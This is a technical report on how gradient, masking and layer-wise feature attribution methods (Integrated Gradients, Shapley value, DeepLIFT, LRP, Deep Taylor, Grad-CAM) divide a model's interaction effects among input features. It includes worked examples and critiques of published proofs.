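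For the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$, Integrated Gradients gives the three features two fifths, one fifth and two fifths, while the Shapley value gives each a third. The rules agree on every term in which all features have the same degree, such as a product of two different features. They first differ on terms of total degree three, so an experiment that stops at second-order terms, as the authors' own comparison of formulas with methods does, can't distinguish them.

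In 2021 Deng and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on the function $x_1x_2^2 + x_1^3x_2 + x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ at the input $(10,2,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ about 1,593 and $x_2$ about 567, while the Shapley value gives each about 1,087. They suggest that the Integrated Gradients split suits investors, since whoever puts in more money deserves a higher return. For neighbouring pixels they prefer the equal split, because a brighter pixel is not necessarily more important.

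The investor analogy fits the rule only loosely, because the fraction of a term that a feature gets depends on its exponent and not on its value. If the model consisted of $x_1^3x_2$ alone, $x_1$ would get three quarters of it even if $x_1$ were 1 and $x_2$ were 100. Values matter because they set the sizes of the terms. At $(10,2,1)$ the term $x_1^3x_2$ equals 2,000 and $x_1x_2^2$ only 40, so the term that favours $x_1$ dominates. If we exchange the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two terms equal 80 and 200, and Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ more, about 161 against 143. So brighter pixels can gain under this method, as Deng and colleagues warn, but only if the model has terms in which their exponents are high.

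Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution, often a normal distribution centred on the input. The sharing rule is the same for every baseline and its fractions depend only on the exponents, so we can average each term first and share it afterwards. With the two baselines used above, Integrated Gradients gives $(5,4)$ from $(0,0)$. From $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$, $x_1$ gets its independent effect of 2.75, half of the 1.5 term and two thirds of the 0.75 term, for a total of 4, and $x_2$ gets 2.75. The averages, 4.5 and 3.375, add up to 7.875, which is the output minus the average of the two baseline outputs.

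### A joint effect of zero

The claim that all fourteen methods share out the same effects has two versions in the 2023 paper. One assigns a weight to each interaction effect $J(S)$, as in the equation given at the start of this report, and the other assigns a weight to each Taylor term. To get from the terms to the set, Deng and colleagues divide what the feature receives from all terms of the set by the total effect of the set:

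$$w_{i,S} = \frac{\sum_{\kappa} w_{i,\kappa}\, I(\kappa)}{J(S)}$$

where the sum runs over the degree vectors whose features are exactly $S$. The division fails if $J(S)$ is zero, and this can happen when the terms themselves are large. Consider

$$g(x_1,x_2) = 6x_1^2x_2 - 6x_1x_2^2$$

at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. All four masked outputs are 0, so every dividend is 0. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds of the first term and one third of the second, $4 - 2 = 2$. It gives $x_2$ one third of the first and two thirds of the second, $2 - 4 = -2$. No weight multiplied by 0 makes 2, so the set-level weight does not exist. The term-level weights are still 2/3 and 1/3.

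A model that always outputs 0 has the same masked outputs as $g$, and so the same dividends, but Integrated Gradients gives $(0,0)$ for it and $(2,-2)$ for $g$. Therefore no formula based only on dividends can reproduce Integrated Gradients. The Harsanyi set, which contains every division of the dividends into non-negative shares, contains only $(0,0)$ here, so $(2,-2)$ lies outside it.

Set-level weights can be useless even when they exist. If we change the second coefficient in $g$ from 6 to 5.9, the pair has a dividend of 0.1 and Integrated Gradients gives about $(2.03, -1.93)$, so the weights are about 20.3 and $-19.3$. These look extreme as fractions of an effect, although the method gives each feature either one third or two thirds of each term.

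The attributions $(2,-2)$ reflect how $g$ behaves between the baseline and the input. Along the straight line connecting them, the output of $g$ stays at 0, but at every point on the way a small increase in $x_1$ alone would raise it and a small increase in $x_2$ alone would lower it by the same amount. Masking methods never evaluate $g$ at those points and measure no effect, so the Shapley value and Occlusion-1 both give $(0,0)$. The problem does not arise for them, because they treat all terms of a set alike and so have one fixed weight for the set.

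### Gradient×Input and Grad-CAM

Gradient×Input multiplies the slope at the input by the value of the feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$$

It uses a baseline of zero. In the running example, the slopes at $(1,1)$ are $1 + 12 = 13$ and $2 + 6 = 8$, so the attributions are $(13, 8)$. They add up to 21, while the output is 9.

The derivation that follows is not in the 2023 proof, but it uses the same Taylor terms at the baseline as the rules above. The slope of a term $I(\kappa)$ in $x_i$ brings down the factor $\kappa_i$, and multiplying by $x_i$ restores the lost power. Nothing averages over the path this time, so nothing divides by $K$:

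$$a_i = \sum_{\kappa} \kappa_i\, I(\kappa)$$

Gradient×Input gives each feature the whole term multiplied by that feature's degree in it. In the running example, $x_1$ gets $1 + 2 \cdot 6 = 13$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + 1 \cdot 6 = 8$. In total, the method gives out each term $K$ times, where $K$ is the term's total degree, which here makes $1 + 2 + 3 \cdot 6 = 21$. It repeats independent terms as well, so for a model with the single term $x_1^3$ it would give $x_1$ three times its real effect. If all terms of a model have the same total degree, Gradient×Input equals Integrated Gradients multiplied by that degree, and the two methods rank the features identically.

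Counting terms too often can also make an attribution too small, because terms can have opposite signs. Take $f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$ at $x = 2$, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Its terms are $2 - 2 + 1.33 - 0.67 + \dots$, which add up to 0.86. Gradient×Input multiplies them by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which gives $2 - 4 + 4 - 2.67 + \dots = 0.27$. Repeated counting of the negative terms thus produces the familiar problem of a method missing most of an effect because the slope has become small.

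Grad-CAM attributes the output of an image network to the activations in an intermediate convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. The layer has channels, each with one activation for every location in the image. For each channel $k$, Grad-CAM averages the slope of the output with respect to the channel's activations over all locations to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then multiplies each activation by its channel's weight, sums over the channels at each location, and sets negative totals to zero.

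Deng and colleagues omit the last of these steps in their analysis. They build on an earlier result by Grad-CAM's inventors, which showed that the method treats the network as a linear function of the channel averages. A linear function has only terms of degree 1, so there are no interaction effects to share out, and each activation receives its own independent effect in full.

The theorem applies to this linear stand-in, though, not to the network. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 at each of two locations, and the slopes of the network's output there are 3 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its own slope gives 6 and 2. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average slope of 2, which gives 4 and 4, the exact values for the stand-in.

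Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the rest of the network depends only on the channel averages, a channel's total attribution is the output's slope with respect to the channel's average, times that average. This is Gradient×Input applied to the averages, so the derivation above carries over. If the final layers computed the running example from two channel averages of 1, the channels would get 13 and 8. If the network ends in a linear function of the averages, all terms have degree 1 and Grad-CAM divides the output correctly, up to a constant. They defended Grad-CAM on similar grounds, arguing that it explains only the classifier at the end of the network, which a linear function can approximate much more easily than the whole network.

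### The eight rules together

The table gives the share of each Taylor term that a feature receives, with the expansion taken at the baseline. The last column gives the attributions for the running example.

| Method | Terms with this feature alone | Interaction terms that contain the feature | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | all | all | (7, 8) |
| Occlusion-patch | all, plus those of other features in the patch | all, plus any that contain another feature in the patch | (9, 9), both in one patch |
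| Prediction Difference | all, averaged over baselines | all, averaged over baselines | (6, 6), two baselines |
| Shapley value | all | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | (4, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients | all | $\kappa_i/K$ | (5, 4) |
| Expected Gradients | all, averaged over baselines | $\kappa_i/K$, averaged over baselines | (4.5, 3.375), two baselines |
| Gradient×Input | $\kappa_i$ times the term | $\kappa_i$ times the term | (13, 8) |
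| Grad-CAM | all, in the linear stand-in | none exist in the stand-in | (13, 8), if the features are channel averages |

The row for Gradient×Input differs from the one in Deng and colleagues' table, where the method allocates only the independent term of degree 1. If we take that term at the baseline, as their definition requires, the attributions for the running example would be $(1,2)$, but the method gives $(13,8)$.

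### Expanding at the input instead

Their proof expands the output at zero as a Taylor series around the input $x$, keeps the terms of degree 1, and rearranges. The slopes in those terms are taken at the input, as they are in Gradient×Input. The theorem's formula is therefore identical to the method's own formula, so the reported fitting error for Gradient×Input had to be zero.

Both series add up to the same change in output, but they divide it differently. For the running example, the terms are:

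| Degree vector | Series at the baseline | Series at the input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 13 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −6 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −12 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 |

At the input, the independent effects are 7 and 8 and the joint effect is $-6$. Unlike the dividends, these effects measure what we lose when we remove features from the full input. The joint effect is negative because the loss from removing both features is 6 less than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

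A method has one set of attributions but can have two rules, one for each series. We can work them out for the running example:

| Method | Rule at the baseline | Rule at the input | Attribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | every term with the feature, in full: 1 + 6 | only terms with the feature alone: 13 − 6 | 7 |
| Gradient×Input | degree times each term: 1 + 12 | only the term of degree 1: 13 | 13 |
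| Integrated Gradients | share by degree: 1 + 4 | share by degree: 13 − 6 − 6 + 4 | 5 |
| Shapley value | equal shares: 1 + 3 | equal shares: 13 − 6 − 3 | 4 |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value each keep the same sharing rule whether we start from the baseline or from the input. Integrated Gradients follows the same straight line in both directions, and the Shapley value gives the same result whether it averages over all orders of switching features on or all orders of switching them off. The rules of the other two methods change with the starting point.

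This explains why Deng and colleagues reversed their judgement of Occlusion-1. In 2020 they expanded at the input. Occlusion-1 moves only one feature away from the input, so every term that contains a second feature has a factor of zero, and they concluded that the method fails to attribute interactions. In 2021 they listed it among the methods without feature interaction. In 2023 they expanded at the baseline and objected that the method assigns every interaction several times. The attributions, 7 and 8, are the same under both expansions. They likewise first said that Occlusion-patch neglects interactions between patches, and later that it credits pixels with interactions that do not involve them.

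Either series can validly describe a method, but the weights of two methods are comparable only if they refer to the same terms. The 2023 paper describes Gradient×Input with the series around the input and Occlusion-1 with the series around the baseline, so it finds that Gradient×Input omits effects and Occlusion-1 repeats them. With the series around the input, both methods omit terms. Occlusion-1 leaves out the interactions, and Gradient×Input leaves out everything above degree 1. With the series around the baseline, both methods repeat terms. Occlusion-1 counts each term once for each feature in it, and Gradient×Input counts each term once for each unit of its total degree.

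## Sharing rules of methods that pass scores back layer by layer

The other six methods are all back-propagation methods, which work on a network one unit at a time. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to the total:

$$y = \sigma(z_1 + \dots + z_n + s)$$

Here $z_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, its value times its weight, and $s$ is the bias. A back-propagation method first gives the output unit a score, such as the change in its value from the baseline. It divides this score among the unit's inputs, which are mostly units of the layer below, then divides each input's score the same way, and so on down to the features. A unit that feeds several others gets part of its score from each of them.

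The methods differ in how they divide the score of a single unit. Deng and colleagues therefore analyse five of the six by treating one unit as the whole model and the activations of the layer below as its features. The score to divide is then the change in the unit's output, $\Delta y$. Inside a network the unit may have a different score $a$, and the method multiplies every share by $m = a/\Delta y$, the unit's multiplier.

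### The ten terms of a cubic unit

Consider a unit with three inputs, a cubic activation function and no bias:

$$y = (z_1+z_2+z_3)^3$$

The contributions are $(2, 1, -1)$ and the baseline is zero, so the output is $(2 + 1 - 1)^3 = 8$. Real networks rarely use cubes, but we use one here because it has only ten Taylor terms, few enough to list in full.

| Inputs in the term | Terms | Values | Total |
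|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $z_1^3$ | 8 | 8 |
| $z_2$ | $z_2^3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $z_3$ | $z_3^3$ | −1 | −1 |
| $z_1, z_2$ | $3z_1^2z_2$, $3z_1z_2^2$ | 12, 6 | 18 |
| $z_1, z_3$ | $3z_1^2z_3$, $3z_1z_3^2$ | −12, 6 | −6 |
| $z_2, z_3$ | $3z_2^2z_3$, $3z_2z_3^2$ | −3, 3 | 0 |
| all three | $6z_1z_2z_3$ | −12 | −12 |

The six methods divide the output of 8 as follows.

| Method | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
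| LRP-ε, with negligible ε | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Deep SHAP | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 12 | 6 | −10 |
| Deep Taylor | 5⅓ | 2⅔ | 0 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 2 and β = −1 | 10⅔ | 5⅓ | −8 |

Every row adds up to 8, so completeness can't separate these methods.

### Rescale, Deep SHAP and RevealCancel

DeepLIFT Rescale compares each contribution with its value at the baseline and divides the unit's score in proportion to the differences $\Delta z_i$:

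$$a_i = \frac{\Delta z_i}{\sum_j \Delta z_j}\,\Delta y$$

For a single unit, Rescale gives the same shares as Integrated Gradients. The unit's output depends only on the sum of the contributions, so at any point on the path from baseline to input, its slope is the same for every $z_i$. The average slope along the path is therefore a common factor, and it must equal $\Delta y / \sum_j \Delta z_j$ for the shares to add up to $\Delta y$. Rescale thus divides each Taylor term among the inputs in proportion to their degrees in that term. For $z_1$, the shares are 8 from its own term, $8 + 2$ from the terms with $z_2$, $-8 + 2$ from the terms with $z_3$ and $-4$ from the last term, which add up to 8. The slope argument doesn't need a Taylor series, so Rescale and Integrated Gradients also agree on a single ReLU unit.

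Deep SHAP gives each input its Shapley value within the unit, which splits the total for each set of inputs equally among them. $z_1$ gets $8 + 9 - 3 - 4 = 10$. The largest difference from Rescale is in the score of $z_3$, which falls from −4 to −8. Most of this comes from the two terms that contain only $z_1$ and $z_3$. Rescale shares these by degree, giving $z_3$ a third of −12 and two thirds of 6, which cancel, while Deep SHAP gives it half of their total of −6.

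RevealCancel is a variant of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately, because their effects can cancel during propagation and leave a misleading explanation (Deng et al., 2021). It sums the positive contributions (here 3) and the negative ones (here −1), then computes the Shapley values of the two groups. The positive group alone would produce an output of 27 and the negative group alone −1, while both together produce 8, so their joint effect is −18. Each group is assigned half of this, which leaves 18 for the positive group and −10 for $z_3$. Rescale then divides the 18 between $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the ratio 2 to 1.

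RevealCancel splits every mixed term of the series (one with both positive and negative inputs) equally between the positive and negative groups, and shares by degree within each group. The score of $z_3$ differs from its Deep SHAP score only because of the term $6z_1z_2z_3$, which equals −12. Deep SHAP gives $z_3$ a third of this term because it is one of three inputs, while RevealCancel gives it half because it is the only negative input.

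Some features on the smaller side can therefore lose a lot. If we split $z_1$ into ten inputs of 0.2 each, RevealCancel would still assign −10 to $z_3$, since the method depends only on the group totals.

### Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation. Its αβ version also separates the two signs, but it gives the positive inputs a fixed multiple α of the unit's score and the negative inputs a fixed multiple β. Within each group it divides in proportion to the contributions. For the total to stay the same, α and β must add up to 1. Deep Taylor, as Deng and colleagues define it, is the special case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$:

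$$a_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_{j:\,z_j>0} z_j}\,\Delta y \ \text{ if } z_i > 0, \qquad a_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

In the cubic unit, $z_1$ gets two thirds of 8 and $z_2$ gets one third. As under Rescale, $z_1$ gets its own 8 and $8 + 2$ from its terms with $z_2$. Because the negative input $z_3$ gets no part of any mixed term, $z_1$ also gets the full −6 from its terms with $z_3$ and half of the last term, another −6. These amounts add up to 6. The remaining $-\frac{2}{3}$ is two thirds of $z_3^3 = -1$, an effect that $z_3$ has by itself. The other third goes to $z_2$.

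When there are several negative inputs, Deep Taylor also gives their joint effects to the positive inputs. Suppose two inputs of $-\frac{1}{2}$ each replace $z_3$. The output is still 8, and the terms made up only of negative inputs still add up to −1. The two inputs' independent effects total $-\frac{1}{4}$ and their interaction is $-\frac{3}{4}$. Deep Taylor gives both amounts to $z_1$ and $z_2$. Deng and colleagues criticise the method for assigning interactions among negative inputs to unrelated positive ones. Their proof shows that it also assigns the negative inputs' independent effects to positive inputs.

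LRP-αβ makes the same kind of transfer in both directions. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, $z_3$ gets minus the entire output, or −8. This score includes −1 times the 27 that the positive inputs produce without $z_3$. If $z_3$ were only −0.1, the output would be about 24.4, and $z_3$ would get about −24.4. An almost irrelevant input can therefore receive a score equal in magnitude to the whole output because it is the only negative one.

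The sharing rule of Deep Taylor isn't unique, even with the expansion point fixed at the baseline. In 2021, Deng and colleagues shared the mixed terms in proportion to the sizes of the positive contributions, whereas the 2023 rule uses their degrees. For the term $3z_1^2z_3 = -12$, the 2023 rule gives everything to $z_1$. The 2021 rule gives −8 to $z_1$ and −4 to $z_2$, although $z_2$ does not occur in the term. Summed over all mixed terms, both rules give −12 to $z_1$ and −6 to $z_2$. So whether Deep Taylor gives mixed effects to variables outside the term depends on which of the two equivalent formulas we use. Both formulas transfer $z_3$'s own effect to other variables.

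### LRP-ε and ReLU units

LRP-ε divides a unit's score in proportion to the contributions, without comparing them with a baseline:

$$a_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j + s \pm \epsilon}\,a$$

The small number ε, which has the same sign as the total, prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, the method gives the same result as Rescale for any unit with no bias and a baseline of zero.

Deng and colleagues' theorem for LRP-ε, unlike the other five, covers a whole network, provided all activation functions are ReLU. It relies on an earlier proof that the method then equals Gradient×Input. An active ReLU unit's output equals the total $\sum_j z_j + s$, so the unit passes $z_i\,a/y$ to input $i$, which is the input's value times its weight times the multiplier $a/y$. Adding up what an input receives from all the units it feeds and dividing by its value gives its own multiplier, the sum of the weights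 times the multipliers above. This is the chain rule, so each feature's multiplier is the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives Gradient×Input.

Gradient×Input and LRP-ε give different scores for the cubic unit. Its slope at the input is $3 \cdot 2^2 = 12$, so Gradient×Input gives $(24, 12, -12)$, three times the LRP-ε scores. On a ReLU unit with the same contributions, the output is 2 and both methods give $(2, 1, -1)$. Biases also receive a share of the output. If the ReLU unit had a bias of −1, its output would be 1, but the three inputs would still get 2 in total, leaving −1 for the bias.

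### When one-layer rules add up to a rule for the network

The other five theorems describe a single unit. Deng and colleagues state this restriction. They left all six propagation methods out of their numerical tests because the formulas mainly explain layer-wise rules. Explaining an image requires the sharing rule for pixels, which the theorems provide only if the rules for individual units combine into it.

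Rescale matches Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP matches the Shapley value, when the output is a weighted sum of units that take their inputs directly from the features. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both linear, so we can attribute each unit separately and add the results. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ equals $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the ReLU unit outputs 0 at both points, so Rescale gives neither feature anything from it, and the attributions are $(1,0)$, the same as Integrated Gradients gives for the whole function. Deep SHAP gives the features $\frac{1}{2}$ and $-\frac{1}{2}$ from the unit, because $x_1$ alone would have raised its output to 1 and $x_2$ cancels this. The unit has a weight of −1, so the attributions for the whole function are $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$, which are also its Shapley values.

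With a second nonlinear layer, the agreement can fail. Take a network that detects whether three features are all present:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(h + x_3 - 1)$$

At the input $(1,1,1)$ both units output 1, and at the baseline $(0,0,0)$ both output 0.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, whole network | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Integrated Gradients, whole network | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
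| Deep SHAP | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Both layer-wise methods divide the output equally between $h$ and $x_3$, then divide $h$'s half between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Their result differs from the Shapley value because $x_3$ comes last in a third of the orders in which three features can arrive, but in half of the orders when it is one of two inputs to the final unit. It differs from Integrated Gradients because, as all the features rise together from 0 to 1, $h$ stays at 0 until they are halfway, while Rescale treats $h$ and $x_3$ as if they rose at the same rate.

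For feature values between 0 and 1, the network computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is symmetric in the three features. We could rewire it to combine $x_2$ and $x_3$ first without changing any output in that range, and the larger share would move to $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to DeepLIFT and LRP in 2017. They argued for implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. In 2021, Deng and colleagues expected Rescale's explanations to resemble those of Integrated Gradients when a network has few layers. The example has only two layers, but the share Rescale gives $x_3$ is 1.5 times what it should be.

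Layer-wise Shapley values can give a nonzero score to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose two hidden units each copy $x_1$, a third copies $x_2$, and the output unit computes $(x_1 - x_1 + x_2)^3$. The copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the function is $x_2^3$. At the input $(1,1)$, the output unit receives contributions of 1, −1 and 1, and their Shapley values are 2, −3 and 2. Deep SHAP adds the scores of the two copies, so $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets 2. The whole-network Shapley value gives $(0,1)$. Rescale also gives $(0,1)$, because it passes 1 and −1 to the two copies. Deep Taylor passes nothing to the negative copy and gives each feature $\frac{1}{2}$.

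Completeness holds across many layers. As long as each unit passes on its whole score, the attributions of the features add up to the change in the network's output. The Taylor rules for single units do not hold across layers in general, so we can learn little from a unit's table of weights about how a deep network's interaction effects reach the features.

### Root points and the theory of Deep Taylor

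*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon et al., 2015) introduced Deep Taylor with its own theory, which was meant to apply across layers. The method expands a unit's score to first order around a root point, a nearby input at which that score is zero. Each input gets its slope times its distance from the root point, and the method then expands the resulting scores in the same way one layer down.

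A unit has many root points. Take a ReLU unit with weights $(1,1,-1)$ and inputs $(2,1,1)$, whose contributions are again $(2,1,-1)$ and whose output is 2. Three common choices give these scores:

| Root point | Scores |
|---|---|
| All inputs at zero (LRP-ε without the ε) | (2, 1, −1) |
| Shrink the positive contributions until the output reaches zero | (1⅓, ⅔, 0) |
| The nearest point at which the output reaches zero | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) |

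All three sets of scores add up to 2, but the third input's score is negative in one, zero in another and positive in the third. Shrinking the positive contributions produces the rule that Deng and colleagues call Deep Taylor.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, asked whether the theory justifies any such choice in a deep network. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, so a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region. This weakens one reason for the method, which was to avoid root points so close to the input that the difference means nothing to a person.

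They also show that if the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the network's gradient times the difference between the input and the root point. With a root point of zero, this is Gradient×Input, whose noisy gradients the method was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their rate of change enters the scores of the layer below. The theory doesn't limit this rate, so they write that "any explanation could be justified" by a suitable choice of root points. Smooth activation functions would remove the problem of regions but create another, because each layer adds derivatives one order higher.

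Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules choose root points in the same region as the input, using 1,000 inputs to a random, untrained ReLU network with three layers of ten units. They checked only whether the slopes at the root point and the input were equal, which is necessary but not sufficient for the two to share a region. All four rules they tried produced some root points that failed this check. Under the γ-rule, which favours positive contributions without excluding negative ones, only 38.7% of root points passed, and 13.85% had the same network output as the original input. One network is enough to refute a general guarantee, as they argue, but the percentages may be quite different for trained networks.

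The Deep Taylor rule has a more practical defect, which can't be seen in a single unit and appears only when a network uses the rule in many layers. Every share is zero or positive, and each unit's shares add up to 1. Suppose unit A passes 70% of its score to C and 30% to D, and unit B passes 40% and 60%. If three successive layers repeat this pattern, a score that starts entirely in A ends up divided 58 to 42, and one that starts in B is divided 56 to 44. If A and B stood for two classes, their heatmaps would be almost identical. In 2020, Sixt and colleagues showed that products of such positive matrices quickly approach a matrix of rank one, in which every starting point leads to the same pattern up to scale. Rescaling the heatmap for display then removes the difference in scale. In their experiments, randomising the last layer's parameters left the explanation unchanged.

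Defenders of LRP have proposed a different mix of rules and new tests. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) kept the positive rule for convolutional layers but used LRP without ε for the final fully connected layers, and the heatmaps then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the convolutional part still produces a fixed pattern, which the upper layers can only brighten or darken in coarse blocks, such as those of an 8 by 8 grid. Arras and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes and claimed that they do not suffer from the problem found in 2020. When Sixt and Landgraf repeated the study with the positive rule, the heatmaps for a correct and an incorrect answer looked the same.

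## Synergy functions and the case for several legitimate sharing rules

Layer-wise methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead describe joint effects as properties of the function alone, and treat each attribution method as a way of distributing those effects. The conference version of their 2023 paper is titled *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*.

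### Splitting a function into pure interactions

A Harsanyi dividend is a number that belongs to one input. If we keep the baseline fixed and let the input vary, the same alternating sum becomes a function:

$$\phi_S(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T)$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call $\phi_S$ the synergy function of the set $S$. In the running example, $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1^2x_2$ with a baseline of zero, the synergy functions are $x_1$, $2x_2$ and $6x_1^2x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, their values are the dividends 1, 2 and 6.

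This definition doesn't involve derivatives, so it also applies to functions that have no Taylor series at the baseline, such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$ and $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at a baseline of zero. For non-negative inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is zero whenever either feature is, so the whole function is the synergy function of the pair. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ splits into $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-\min(x_1,x_2)$.

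A pure interaction of $S$ is a function that depends on every feature in $S$ and no others, and is zero whenever any feature in $S$ is at baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that we can write any function on a box of inputs in exactly one way as a sum of pure interactions of different sets, and that the terms of this sum are the synergy functions.

They get there through a theorem about methods that may score every set of features, from single features up to all $n$ together. Only one such method meets these four conditions:

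- Completeness: the scores of the non-empty sets add up to the change in output.
- Null feature: if the function doesn't depend on a feature, every set that contains the feature scores zero.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: adding a function on which a set scores zero doesn't change that set's score.
- Baseline test: if the output stays constant while only the features in a set vary and all others are at baseline, the set scores zero.

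The proof finds the scores one set at a time. Let $f_S$ be the model with every feature outside $S$ held at baseline. The difference $f - f_S$ is zero when those features are at baseline, so $S$ scores zero on it by the baseline test. By the third condition, $S$ has the same score on $f$ as on $f_S$. If $S$ is a single feature, $f_S$ depends only on that feature, so all other sets score zero on $f_S$, and by completeness the feature's score is the whole change in $f_S$. If $S$ is a pair, we already know the scores of its two members, and completeness leaves one possible value for the pair. The same argument works for larger sets.

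The proof doesn't use full linearity, and three of the four conditions are hard to object to. The baseline test is easier to dispute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it by treating a feature at its baseline value as absent, and someone who defines absence differently has no reason to accept it. The theorem also assumes that every set can have its own score. An attribution method scores only single features, so it has to allocate interaction effects among them, and the four conditions don't determine how.

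### From effects to sharing rules

Linearity, completeness and the null-feature axiom together require an attribution method to divide each synergy function fully among the features in its set, just as they do for dividends. The synergy account leaves out Grad-CAM, which uses no baseline, and methods whose scores depend on a network's internal structure, so it covers fewer methods than the Taylor account of Deng and colleagues.

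The version of the symmetry axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use requires that relabelling the features, along with their values and baselines, relabels the scores in the same way. For a method that uses only masked outputs, this forces the equal split. Integrated Gradients also satisfies the axiom. Relabelling turns $6x_1^2x_2$ into $6x_1x_2^2$, a different function, and the larger share moves with the exponent. So we can't use this axiom to choose between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients unless we have already decided to look only at masked outputs.

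Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the equal split can be crude. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input $(2,2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, which they find "much more equitable". Which split is better depends on what the scores are for. If they are meant to measure sensitivity, $x_1$ should get more, because the output responds far more strongly to it. But there is a reason to split the output equally when the scores are meant to show which features the prediction needed, since removing either one brings the output to zero.

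Fixed fractions for each set of features can't describe Integrated Gradients, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn look at how a method scores monomials, which are products of powers of the features' distances from the baseline. Each monomial is a pure interaction of the features in it. Their theorem covers methods that apply to all analytic functions, roughly those that have a Taylor series around every point. If such a method is linear, and its scores for successive Taylor approximations at the baseline converge to its scores for the function itself, then its scores for monomials determine the whole method. Each approximation is a sum of monomials, so linearity gives its scores, and the function's scores are the limit of those. Integrated Gradients is the only such method that shares every monomial in proportion to the features' exponents.

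We could therefore design a new method just by choosing how to divide monomials, but the theorem doesn't help us choose. The Shapley value is also linear, and the masked outputs it uses converge wherever the Taylor approximations do, so its equal split of each monomial determines it in the same way.

The theorem also covers fewer models than Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest. They write that every analytic function has a convergent Taylor expansion at the baseline, and they include networks with sigmoid units as an example. But a sigmoid's series around zero converges only between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If the unit's input is 5, the Taylor approximations diverge, and so do their Integrated Gradients scores. The continuity condition therefore makes sense only for models whose series converges all the way to the input.

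### Criteria that single out one method

Path methods move from the baseline to the input along some path and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. A path is monotone if no feature moves backwards along it. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line. The Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths that each move one feature at a time.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy a list of basic axioms, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Both claims had gaps, partly because the argument borrowed theorems about cost-sharing, a setting significantly different from machine learning. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) re-examined the argument, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution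 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) repaired it.

The repaired version of the first claim adds a condition called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. For analytic models, a method satisfies this condition, completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are both such averages, so the basic axioms do not determine which to use, even with the added condition.

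The second claim failed because the symmetry condition applies only when two interchangeable features have the same value and the same baseline. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path may be straight in those cases and bend in all others. For example, such a method could move $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ whenever the features' values or baselines differ. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, this method gives $(0,1)$, whereas Integrated Gradients gives $(1,0)$.

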